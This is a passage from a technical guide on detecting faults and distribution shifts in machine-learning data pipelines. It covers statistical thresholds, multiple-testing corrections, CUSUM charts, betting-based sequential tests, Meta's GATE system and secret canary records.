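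The example thresholds in software documentation are not a reliable guide. An example for Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, which Tu and colleagues reproduce, allows any one company's share of the records to change by 0.001. With two batches of 10,000 records, chance alone would push the share of a company that supplies a tenth of them past this limit about 80% of the time. The same example sets a limit of 0.01 for payment types, and the default in Google's BigQuery, mentioned earlier, is 0.3. All three limits apply to the same measure, so an engineer who copies one of them is in effect choosing a sensitivity at random.

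### Testing thousands of columns

The 15 false alarms a day that 300 columns produce at the 5% level become about 1,000 with 20,000 columns.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, as in the separate KS tests of the 2018–2019 image study. Each column's p-value must then fall below 0.05 / 20,000, or 0.0000025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all columns to at most 5%. This reduces power less than one might expect from such a small threshold. For batches of 1,000 records, the KS limit slightly less than doubles, from 0.061 to 0.117. To detect a given change with 80% power, the team needs about four times as many records as for a single test. Permutation tests become slow, though, because their smallest possible p-value is 1 / (number of shuffles + 1), so reaching 0.0000025 takes about 400,000 shuffles per column.

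The alternative is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A program sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position i at which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × 0.05 / N

It then raises an alarm for that column and every column before it in the list.

Suppose a broken upstream program alters 200 of the 20,000 columns, and 180 of these have p-values below 0.00045. About nine of the 19,800 unchanged columns will also fall below 0.00045 by chance. The 189th smallest p-value must be below 189 × 0.05 / 20,000, or 0.00047, so the procedure flags all 189 columns. Nine of the alarms, or about 5%, are false. Bonferroni would flag only the altered columns with p-values below 0.0000025, a limit nearly 190 times stricter.

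On a day when nothing has changed, both methods keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%. They differ when many columns change at once, which is common because one faulty program often fills many columns. False-discovery control is therefore the better default for finding how far a fault has spread. Bonferroni is preferable if a single alarm stops the training run. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, but not for every kind of dependence between columns.

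Neither correction distinguishes large changes from small ones. With batches of a million records, ordinary daily variation can push thousands of p-values below even the Bonferroni limit, so the team still needs to set the smallest change that should trigger an alarm.

### Learning limits from past batches

If a column's null rate has stayed between 8% and 12% for a month, a rate of 20% is unusual whatever a significance test shows. Thresholds based on history account for real day-to-day variation, and a program can set them automatically.

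Tu and colleagues built such a system, Auto-Validate-by-History, at Microsoft. It computes a range of measurements on each past batch of a column, including row counts, averages, null rates and distances from the previous batch. For each measurement, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ over those batches and considers limits of the form μ ± β. It then estimates how often a normal batch would fall outside those limits.

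The general estimate uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

false-alarm rate ≤ (σ / β)²

Suppose that on average 90% of a column's values are present, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Limits of 85% and 95% are five standard deviations from the mean, so the false-alarm rate is at most (1/5)², or 4%. Limits of 80% and 100% lower that maximum to 1%.

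Distances need only an upper limit, because unusually similar batches are not a problem. The system sets this limit using Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality with the bound σ² / (σ² + β²). It assumes that averages, row counts and shares follow a normal distribution, which gives much tighter limits. The table shows how many standard deviations from the mean the limits are under each method.

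| Target false-alarm rate | Chebyshev | Cantelli | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 32 | 3.3 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 3.9 |

At a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Chebyshev's limits for the share of values present would run from 58% to beyond 100%, which is nearly useless, while the normal distribution gives 87% to 93%. The narrower limits require a stronger assumption. An average over many independent records tends towards a normal distribution, but records are not independent when a public holiday can change them all at once. The inequalities also require the true mean and standard deviation, which a program can only estimate from a few weeks of data, so the false-alarm rates they give are approximate.

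Some measurements have a trend. If a website's traffic keeps growing, its row count will eventually exceed any fixed limit. The system therefore tests whether each measurement is stable over time. If one isn't, the system tests the change from the previous batch or from the same day a week earlier, and ignores the measurement if no such adjustment makes it stable.

To choose among the many possible limits, the system damages copies of the column in 60 ways. For example, it multiplies numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, blanks out some values, or changes upper case to lower case. It then repeatedly adds the limit that catches the most new kinds of damage relative to its estimated false-alarm rate. The estimated rates of all the chosen limits must add up to no more than the target, as in a Bonferroni correction. The final set is usually small enough for an engineer to read and approve, with a median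 of three limits for a numeric column and two for a text column.

The researchers tested the system on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines, each with 60 consecutive batches. To measure false alarms, they ran 60,000 tests in which they gave the system 30 batches and had it check the next real batch for faults. They counted every alarm as false because they had inspected 100 of the columns by hand and found no faults. To measure detection, they replaced the next batch with a similar column from elsewhere in Microsoft's data, 20 times for each column.

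Auto-Validate-by-History outperformed more than 20 other methods on a combination of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of faults caught). Google's and Amazon's tools, with their recommended settings, raised few false alarms but missed many of the faults. Auto-Validate-by-History's actual false-alarm rate stayed below its target. It worked best with 28 days of history, but 7 days gave competitive results. It also detected all three past incidents that Microsoft's engineers could identify, including one in which a daily file grew from about 4 KB to 21 KB.

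These results are encouraging for accidental faults. However, the detection tests were artificial, and a second set used the same ten types of damage that the system trains on, which gave it an advantage. It did worst on numbers with a few altered digits, because these barely change any summary statistic for the column. The system also assumes that the historical data is clean.

Leaving out the distances between batches made little difference to accuracy, so a team can get most of the benefit from the batch summaries it already keeps. This should save storage, because computing the distances requires a copy of the previous data. At low targets, Cantelli's limits are so wide that the distances may rarely have been useful anyway.

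The target false-alarm rate applies to each column separately. With 20,000 columns, a rate of 0.1% allows up to 20 false alarms per run, and a rate of 0.01% allows up to two.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

The right false-alarm rate depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If faults affect a share r of batches, the expected cost per batch is

(1 − r) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm) + r × (1 − power) × (cost of a missed fault)

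Suppose a false alarm costs $200 in engineering time and a missed fault costs $5,000 in retraining and lost business. The fault raises the share of messages with links from 50% to 55% and occurs in one of every 200 batches of 1,000 messages.

| False-alarm rate | Power | Cost of false alarms | Cost of missed faults | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | $9.95 | $3.00 | $12.95 |
| 1% | 71% | $1.99 | $7.25 | $9.24 |
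| 0.1% | 44% | $0.20 | $14.00 | $14.20 |
| 0.01% | 23% | $0.02 | $19.25 | $19.27 |

Of these four false-alarm rates, 1% has the lowest expected cost. If a missed fault cost $50,000, 5% would be the cheapest of the four, and 10% would be slightly cheaper than that. Checking more messages per batch lowers the expected cost more than any adjustment of the threshold. With 4,000 messages per batch and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the check would catch the same fault 99.9% of the time, and the expected cost would fall to about 23 cents.

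In practice a team can find its threshold as follows:

1. **Decide which changes matter.** Damage copies of a past batch by different amounts, retrain the model on each copy, and note where its accuracy on trusted test data starts to suffer. This gives the minimum size of change for an alarm.
2. **Estimate the costs.** Rough figures are enough, because the best threshold in the table would be the same if a missed fault cost $4,000 or $6,000.
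3. **Measure false alarms.** Run the check on past batches that people have reviewed, comparing each with the reference it would have had at the time.
4. **Measure power.** Run the check on the damaged copies from the first step.
5. **Compare several thresholds.** Choose the one with the lowest total cost, then multiply its false-alarm rate by the number of columns and batches to see whether the team could investigate that many alarms.

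The third step needs more history than most teams expect. A check with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 24% chance of raising no alarms in 28 batches, so four weeks without an alarm can't establish that the rate is 1%. Pooling similar columns or simulating extra batches helps. These rates are also for a single check of each batch, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as daily checks accumulate.

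Many teams will want two thresholds. A lower one can open a ticket for someone to read that week, and a higher one can stop the training run. The team should store both with the batch size it used to set them, because a threshold that suits daily batches of 100,000 records may raise constant false alarms if the pipeline switches to hourly batches of 1,000.

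## Monitoring batch after batch

The false-alarm rates in the last section apply to a single check, but a pipeline with daily batches repeats the check thirty times a month. If nothing has changed and each check has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of thirty independent checks fires is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 3% over a month and 31% over a year, and each check misses more real changes.

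If the team compares every day with the same reference batch, the checks are not independent, because a reference that is unrepresentative by chance affects all thirty comparisons. With a reference no larger than a daily batch, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month drops to about 51%. The average number of false alarms stays at 1.5 a month, so a month with any false alarms has about three on average.

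Separate daily checks also waste evidence, since a small rise that lasts ten days is much stronger evidence than the same rise on one day. Pooling all the data since monitoring began would use that evidence, but ordinary tests don't allow for retesting the pool each day as it grows, either. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and computed a lower bound on that share, with an intended error rate of 10%. When they checked the bound once, after a preset number of flips, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they rechecked it as flips accumulated, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

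A team can divide its error budget among the checks, as in a Bonferroni correction. If the first check gets half of a 5% budget, the second a quarter and so on, the thirtieth gets about 0.000000005%. If the share on day t is instead proportional to 1/t², the thirtieth check gets 0.003%. Both methods keep the total error within 5%, but they don't account for how much the data in successive checks overlaps, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this greatly reduces statistical power.

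### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from quality control in factories. The team picks a daily measurement x, such as a null rate or the share of labels that a reference classifier disagrees with, and expresses it as a number of standard deviations from normal:

z_t = (x_t − μ) / σ

Here μ is the normal value and σ is the normal day-to-day standard deviation, both from past batches. The chart then keeps a running sum, starting from zero:

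S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

A CUSUM chart tracks the sum S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), where z_t is the standardized value for day t, and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. On ordinary days z averages zero, so subtracting k pulls the sum back toward zero. The maximum keeps the sum from going below zero, so a long run of low values can't build up a deficit that a later rise would first have to cancel. A second sum, with −z in place of z, detects falls.

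Suppose the spam filter receives 1,000 messages a day, and the number with links is normally 500, with a standard deviation of 15.8. From day 5, the true share with links rises from 50% to 52%. The table uses the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Messages with links | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 511 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 497 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 505 | 0.32 | 0 |
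| 5 | 521 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 508 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 530 | 1.90 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 517 | 1.08 | 2.82 |
| 9 | 524 | 1.52 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 513 | 0.82 | 4.16 |
| 11 | 528 | 1.77 | 5.43 |

On day 2, for example, S is 0 + 0.70 − 0.5 = 0.20. On day 3 the sum would be −0.49, so S resets to zero. The alarm goes off on day 11, although no single day would have failed even a test at the 5% level.

The chart also helps investigators estimate when the change began and what the new level is. The sum was last at zero on day 4, which suggests that the change began on day 5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives a formula for the new level, μ + σk + σS/N, where N is the number of days since the sum was last zero. Here it gives 500 + 7.9 + 15.8 × 5.43/7, or 520 messages, which matches the true level.

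The chapter compares CUSUM with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when one day's value is more than three standard deviations from normal. The table shows the average number of days until an alarm, with the equivalent shares for the spam filter.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Share of messages with links | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 50% | 370 | 465 |
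| 0.5 | 50.8% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 51.6% | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 53.2% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 54.7% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simpler rule, with fewer false alarms. The simpler rule is slightly faster for large shifts, so many people run both. After repairing a fault, a team can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the average detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, and the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

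The best k is half the shift the team most wants to detect. Among all charts with the same average time between false alarms, this value detects that shift with the shortest delay, according to *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026). A chart with a small k is better for small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones.

The limit h has to rise with the number of columns. One false alarm every 465 days is fine for one column, but at that rate 20,000 columns would produce 43 a day. Raising h from 5 to 10 makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, roughly two a week across all 20,000 columns. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation only doubles, to about 20 days.

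These figures assume that the measurements are independent and roughly normal, with a known mean μ and standard deviation. An error in μ is especially harmful because it accumulates daily. If the estimate is half a standard deviation too low, ordinary data looks like a lasting rise, and the chart raises a false alarm after 38 days on average. A single day's batch therefore gives a poor estimate of μ, but an average over 30 days of ordinary data is usually within about 0.2 standard deviations of the true mean.

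### Tests that remain valid at every look

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. Some newer tests limit the probability of ever raising one, no matter how long the team monitors or how often it checks. They are easiest to understand as bets against the hypothesis that the data hasn't changed.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets 10% of his current money, at even odds, that each new message will contain a link. His money is multiplied by 1.1 if it does and by 0.9 if it doesn't. If half of all messages contain links, the game is fair and his expected wealth stays at $1. Ville's inequality implies that his chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check his total after every message and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

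In general, wealth changes according to

W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t (x_t − μ₀))

where μ₀ is the normal average and λ_t sets the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing x_t. The alarm comes when W_t reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability that the team will accept. Statisticians call this kind of running wealth an e-process. The restaurant-review monitor by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, uses bets of this kind.

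If the share of messages with links rises to 55%, the gambler's wealth typically reaches $20 after about 600 messages. If it rises only to 51%, his wealth shrinks, because 10% is too much to stake on such a small advantage. Practical methods therefore adjust the bet as data arrives.

CUSUM is closely related. For normally distributed measurements and a target shift of one standard deviation, the ideal bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by exp(z − 0.5), so the logarithm of his wealth is the running sum of z − 0.5. CUSUM resets this sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, which is equivalent to topping the gambler back up to $1 whenever he has less. He can then react quickly to a new change even after a year of losses, but the added money breaks the lifetime guarantee.

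Podkopaev and Ramdas apply these ideas to a model's error rate instead of its inputs, so that harmless shifts don't set off alarms. Their test compares a lower bound L_t on the average error over all new records so far with an upper bound U on the error in reference data. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the team will tolerate. L_t has to hold at every time t at once, and the betting argument is one way to construct such a bound. If L_t ever fails with probability at most 4%, and U fails with probability at most 1%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The version for drifting data needs only independent records and a bounded measure of error, so it makes no assumption about the type of shift.

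In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits off-centre consistently raised an alarm, although to a person this looks milder than the other distortions, such as blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them.

The method needs correct labels for at least some new records, and these are often unavailable for deployed models. Training data usually comes with labels, so a team could count an error whenever a frozen reference classifier disagrees with the recorded label. The test would then detect a lasting rise in disagreement without a fixed schedule of checks. Like the single-batch version, it couldn't distinguish bad labels from harder inputs.

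Its main weakness is that the average covers the whole history. If the error rate is 5% for 200 days and then jumps to 15%, the running average takes another 200 days to reach 10%. One remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them fires, but this weakens the guarantee on false alarms. If each test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time until the first one is at least 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a different change-detection method to the same problem, and its expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

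### Monitoring errors with few labels or none

Labels for training data can arrive weeks after the inputs, so later work has tried to do without them. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first model will make large errors. They use older, labelled data to choose a cutoff for the predicted error, then monitor the share of new records above it. The second model's error estimates can be inaccurate as long as it tends to rank records with large errors above those with small ones.

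The researchers created thousands of artificial shifts by withholding certain groups from the training data and gradually reintroducing them. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which substituted predicted errors into the earlier test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On real differences between US states and years in census data, the researchers' method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 1%.

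The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the second model wrongly flags no larger a share of good records than it did in the older data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition was met in only about half of their experiments, although in the others the share was often less than one percentage point too high. A bigger problem for training data is that the method can't detect labels that someone has flipped, because it never uses the new labels.

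Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate a deployed model's error rate by having another model label many records, then using a few true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the labelling model's answers imply an error rate of 8% on the records without true labels. On the records with true labels, its answers imply 9% but the true rate is 12%. The corrected estimate is then 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. A poor labelling model makes this estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

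In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, each step supplied one labelled record and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a test using only the true labels. A label-free method from 2025 raised no alarm. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model answering questions, the combined method again raised the alarm earlier, at about step 500 instead of 530. Better labelling models brought the alarm forward further, to step 450 on average with GPT-4.1.

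These gains are modest, and the researchers accepted a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is too high for a monitor that can stop a training run. With so few labels, collecting a second true label per step may help more than using a better algorithm.

A team can also calibrate an ordinary test by simulation. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores of classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, using a KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference. He ran the monitor on 50 streams in which nothing changed, recorded the largest KS value in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This accounts for repeated checks, but only over streams of the length he tested.

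The monitor detected 87% of the simulated shifts, with an average delay of about 40 prompts for the smaller window. Most of these shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is a large change. When Leong applied the monitor to more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until he recalibrated it on similar traffic. The unchanged streams therefore need to include the variety of data that the pipeline normally receives. A team could build them from past batches that people have approved, keeping each day's data together.

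### GATE at Meta

Meta's engineers wanted to stop models from retraining on bad data, but their datasets had tens of thousands of features (columns). They first set alerts for any feature whose share of non-null values fell by more than 30%. Shankar and colleagues report that this produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. Months of adjusting the threshold didn't help, because the best value differed between datasets.

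Shankar and colleagues then built a system called GATE, which works from daily summaries instead of the raw data. Each day it does the following:

1. **Summarise every feature.** The system records the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the approximate number of distinct values, the share of the commonest value, and the Wasserstein-1 distance from the previous day.
2. **Compare with the last seven days.** It converts each of these six statistics to a z-score by subtracting the average of the previous seven days and dividing by their standard deviation.
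3. **Average over clusters.** Using about a month of earlier summaries, the system groups features whose statistics rise and fall together. It then averages the absolute z-scores within each cluster, which gives six numbers per cluster.
4. **Compare with earlier days.** The system treats these numbers as a point in space, measures its distance to each earlier day's point, and averages the distances to the nearest ones, leaving out days already known to be bad. A large average distance triggers an alarm.

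The second step alone would raise too many alarms. With a baseline of seven days, a normally distributed statistic will fall beyond three standard deviations by chance about 3% of the time, not the usual 0.3%. Across 20,000 features, that is about 600 false alarms a day for each statistic. Clustering helps because many features are near-copies of one another, such as whether someone watched a video for one second, two seconds or five. The last step helps because a day can be unusual compared with the past week but similar to some earlier day.

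Clustering also hides narrow faults. The researchers set the number of clusters by counting how many independent patterns explain 95% of the variation in the summaries. If each day counts as one observation, 30 days can contain at most 29 such patterns, so 20,000 features would form clusters of about 700 on average. In a cluster that size, one broken feature with a z-score of 20 would raise the average by less than 0.03. GATE is therefore better at catching faults that affect many related features, so a team should check the few columns that matter most separately.

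### The Instagram case study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets from the summer of 2022. Each covered about a month and had at least 20,000 features, which models used to predict whether someone would click on recommended media. The researchers counted a day as bad if the model's loss rose too far above its seven-day average, its predicted probabilities no longer matched how often people clicked, or clicks fell sharply. They repeated the analysis with three sets of limits, from mild to severe. An engineer confirmed that the bad days involved problems that needed fixing.

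Their main measure was precision at 90% recall, the share of alarms that are correct when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of bad days. They compared their method with an earlier one that also measures the distance to past days but doesn't use clusters or seven-day baselines.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days that were bad | 17% to 33% | 44% to 59% |
| GATE's precision at 90% recall, relative to the earlier method | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |

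In the second dataset, raising an alarm every day would have been right 44% to 59% of the time, which left less room for improvement. GATE's precision on this dataset, averaged over all thresholds, was about 10% lower than the earlier method's.

These comparisons are based on very few days. Under the strictest definition, the first dataset had about five bad days, so 90% recall meant catching all five, and the least unusual of them alone determined the threshold. Two fewer false alarms, three instead of five, would raise precision from 50% to 63%. The researchers also chose each threshold after seeing which days had been bad, which a team setting one in advance can't do. The study is good evidence that clustering reduces false alarms in data like Instagram's, but the factor of 2.9 could easily be quite different in another month.

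Before building GATE, the researchers tested each feature separately and counted how many had changed. Wasserstein-1 worked best among the two-sample tests, while KS gave many false alarms. They say KS can be large even when only 1% of records are outliers, too few to harm the model. This doesn't fit the standard KS statistic, which can shift by at most 0.01 when 1% of records change, whereas Wasserstein-1 has no such limit. In a very large batch, however, a shift of 0.01 is still highly significant. Their versions of the tests also used 99 stored percentiles instead of every value, so other implementations may rank the tests differently. The Wasserstein-1 test matched GATE's precision on the most severe failures in the first dataset, but it needed repeated resampling, which made it too slow for more than about 10,000 features. GATE took about five seconds a day, or 50 with the clustering.

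GATE also helped engineers find the cause of a drop in one model's performance, which they had already spent several days looking for. The model had more than 10,000 features, most of which had at least one unusual statistic, so a list of anomalies was useless. The cluster that GATE ranked as most unusual contained many features with audio-related names and abnormal Wasserstein-1 distances, which led the engineers to a bug involving sound.

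The system needs some history before it is useful. During the first week its alarms seemed almost random, and Shankar and colleagues suggest relying on simpler rules until enough history has built up.

### Weekdays and holidays

A seven-day baseline pools weekdays with weekends, so it has the weakness described earlier. If 50% of messages contain links on weekdays and 40% do at weekends, a normal Saturday gets a z-score of −1.5, the same as a Tuesday on which a fault has removed a fifth of the links.

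GATE can help here because it compares a day's data with earlier days. A real weekend changes many clusters at once, while a fault may make only one of them look like a weekend. The faulty Tuesday would then be some distance from both earlier Tuesdays and earlier Saturdays. A monitor that tracks only the share of links can't distinguish the fault from a real weekend.

For a CUSUM chart, the team should subtract each weekday's own average before computing z. Otherwise, regular weekend peaks will push the sum up every week. Eight weeks of history give a rough average for each weekday but a poor estimate of that weekday's standard deviation. If weekdays vary by similar amounts, the team can subtract the seven averages and then estimate one standard deviation from all 56 days.

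Holidays are harder to monitor because each comes once a year. Shankar and colleagues mention shopping events such as Black Friday, which temporarily raise clicks on advertisements. They suggest showing engineers which earlier unusual days resemble the new one, since Christmas may look like Thanksgiving. Adding a note about the holiday to the alarm is safer than switching the monitor off, because faults can happen on holidays too.

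### Slow change and moving references

A moving baseline shifts along with the data, so it can miss a gradual change. Suppose a column's average rises by the same amount every day, with no random variation. Today's value is four daily steps above the average of the previous seven days, and the standard deviation of those days is 2.16 steps. The z-score is therefore 4 / 2.16, or 1.85, whether the column rises by 0.1% a day or 10%, so a limit of three standard deviations will never detect the rise.

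Shankar and colleagues chose moving baselines partly because some features, such as a video's total views, are supposed to keep growing. But a z-score based on the last seven days can't distinguish that growth from the drift in a slowly failing sensor's readings.

Sudden faults also quickly become harder to detect against a moving baseline. If the unit for page age changes from days to hours, the first day's z-score is very large. On the second day, the baseline contains six good days and one bad one, which raises its average and standard deviation. If the good days were identical, the z-score falls to 2.3, however large the fault. On the third day it is 1.5. An engineer who misses the first alarm may not get another, unless the system keeps unapproved batches out of the baseline.

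A fixed reference solves both problems. In the earlier example, the share of messages with links rises from 50% by 0.1 percentage points a day. A CUSUM chart with a fixed mean of 50% would raise an alarm around day 20, when the share is 52%. If the chart used the average of the last seven days instead, the gap between each day's share and that average would stay at 0.4 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. This is less than the k = 0.5 standard deviations that the chart subtracts each day, so the sum would keep returning to zero.

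The team can keep the seven-day baseline for catching sudden faults and compare the baseline itself with the fixed reference once a week. Seven days contain 7,000 messages, so the standard error is 0.6 points instead of the 1.6 for a single day, and the weekly comparison shows a slow rise sooner than one day's data would.

The fixed reference will eventually need replacing, which can hide slow change. If the team adopts a new reference every month, and each differs only slightly from the last, comparisons with the latest reference won't show how far the data has moved in two years. Before adopting a new reference, the team should compare it with both the original and the current one, record which differences it accepts and why, and keep all the old versions. The CUSUMs can then restart from zero at the new level.

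## Inserting canary records and checking them in the pipeline

With canary records, the team doesn't have to choose or update a reference, because it knows what each record should look like at every stage of the pipeline.

### Writing the records and their expected outputs

The team writes canary records that resemble ordinary data and works out what each stage of the pipeline should do to them. For example, a canary for the spam filter could be the message "Win a FREE café voucher", sent from a 30-day-old US account.

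| After this stage | Expected state | Faults the check would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Present exactly once, with the original text, country "US" and account age 30 | A lost record, or a job that ran twice |
| Cleaning | Text in lower case, everything else the same | "caf?" for "café", "us" for "US", or an age of 720 |
| Labelling | Label "spam" | A flipped label or a misread guideline |
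| Storage and joining | Same contents, with the same label attached | Labels that slipped down by one row |

Checking canaries after every stage narrows down the cause of a change. If a canary is correct after cleaning but wrong after labelling, the fault lies between those two checks.

Engineers should work out the expected outputs for canary records by hand or with code separate from the pipeline. If they run the canaries through the pipeline and save the results as the expected outputs, those outputs will include errors from any existing bugs that affect the canaries.

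Pipelines change records on purpose, so the check must compare each canary with the output expected from the current version of the pipeline. An engineer who switches ages from days to hours should update the expected age from 30 to 720 before releasing the new code. Otherwise, the canaries will trigger an alarm that alerts the teams using the data to the change. A second person should approve each update, because anyone who can edit the expected outputs after an alarm can make damage look intentional.

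Some stages remove records on purpose. To test a filter, the team can write one canary that the filter should keep and a similar one that it should remove. Random sampling is harder to check. If a stage randomly keeps 10% of records, about 30 of 300 canaries should survive, with a standard deviation of 5.2, so 12 survivors would be suspicious. Selecting records by a hash of their IDs is better because the team can then predict exactly which canaries will survive.

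### Keeping the canaries secret

The list of canaries should be stored where the pipeline's programs and most of its staff can't read it, because a saboteur who has the list can leave the canaries alone and alter everything else.

*PORs*, by Juels and Kaliski, describes a way to use hidden planted data to check that a storage company still has a customer's file. The customer encrypts the file and mixes in blocks of random values called sentinels, which typically make up about 2% of the stored file. Encryption makes the sentinels look like every other block. Later, the customer names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values, which the company can't supply if it has deleted or changed them.

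In *Integrity Auditing of Outsourced Data*, Xie, Wang and colleagues plant fake rows in an encrypted database. Every row has a checksum, and a fake row's checksum is one higher than it would be if the row were real. Only someone who can decrypt a row can tell whether it is fake. The customer can store the formula that generates the fake rows instead of a list of them.

Encryption can't hide canaries from training programs, because those programs have to read the data. The canaries must therefore have IDs, timestamps and values like those of real records, and they should arrive by the normal route. Three hundred records with consecutive IDs, all created at 3 a.m., would be easy to spot. The team can still borrow the idea of a formula by generating canaries from a secret key.

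Looking up canaries can also reveal which records they are. Juels and Kaliski's scheme allows only a limited number of checks because a request for a sentinel reveals its location. A program that checks training data should therefore read the whole batch or request the canaries along with many ordinary records.

The simplest policy is to remove the canaries just before training and confirm that the number removed matches the number planted. This step requires the list of canaries, so the people who keep that list should run it. Leaving 300 correctly labelled canaries among a million records is unlikely to affect an ordinary classifier. Language models can memorise rare text, however, so canaries that contain invented facts should be removed unless the team plans to look for those facts in the trained model.

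### How many canaries to plant

Suppose a fault alters a random fraction f of all records. Each canary has a chance of 1 − f of escaping, so the chance that all k canaries escape is (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability that the fault alters at least one is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

To reach a detection probability of P, the team needs

k ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of records altered | Canaries for 95% detection | Canaries for 99% detection |
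|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A 95% chance of detecting random damage to a fraction f of records requires about 3 / f canaries. If all 299 canaries are intact, the team can be 95% confident that random damage affected less than 1% of records. A fault that continues for days is easier to catch, because 60 new canaries a day add up to 300 in five days.

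The number of canaries needed to detect a change depends on the fraction of records altered, not on the size of the batch. Widespread faults therefore need few canaries, but small ones need many. If someone alters 20 records at random and canaries make up a share s of the batch, the chance of missing all the changes is about (1 − s)²⁰. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 14% of the batch to be canaries.

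Xie and colleagues tested this with a table of about six million rows, to which they added 10% more fake rows. When they deleted more than 20 rows at random, the deletions went undetected less than 25% of the time. The formula gives about 15% for 20 deletions. But the test required roughly 600,000 fake rows, all of which a training pipeline would probably have to remove.

Juels and Kaliski accept that sentinels will usually miss tiny changes, such as three altered bits, so they add an error-correcting code, which stores enough redundant data to repair small amounts of damage. If the company corrupts 20% of the file, the repair may fail, but each sentinel the customer requests has a one-in-five chance of exposing the damage. For training data, the nearest equivalent to the code is a backup copy.

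Canaries aren't necessary for data that should never change, because the team can compare a random sample of real records with their stored hashes. The same formula applies. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that if 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are damaged, checking 460 blocks at random reveals the damage more than 99% of the time. Canaries are more useful when the pipeline transforms the data and nobody knows what each real record should become.

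There is little published evidence that canaries protect training datasets. The argument for them rests mainly on sampling theory, and the closest experiments concern databases and file storage. Even for databases, Wei and Yu (2014) consider the guarantee from fake data significantly weaker than the guarantee from systems that return a proof with each answer. However, fake data works with unmodified database software.

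### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes that a fault is as likely to hit a canary as any other record. A saboteur who recognises the canaries can avoid them all, so planting more wouldn't help.

Accidental faults can miss canaries too, because they often affect only one source or class. Suppose a supplier that provides 0.1% of the records starts sending prices in the wrong currency. If the team places canaries at random across the whole dataset, it needs 2,995 for a 95% chance that at least one is in that supplier's data. A single canary placed there is certain to catch a fault that affects all the supplier's records. If the fault affects a random tenth of them, the team needs 29 canaries there for a 95% chance of catching it.

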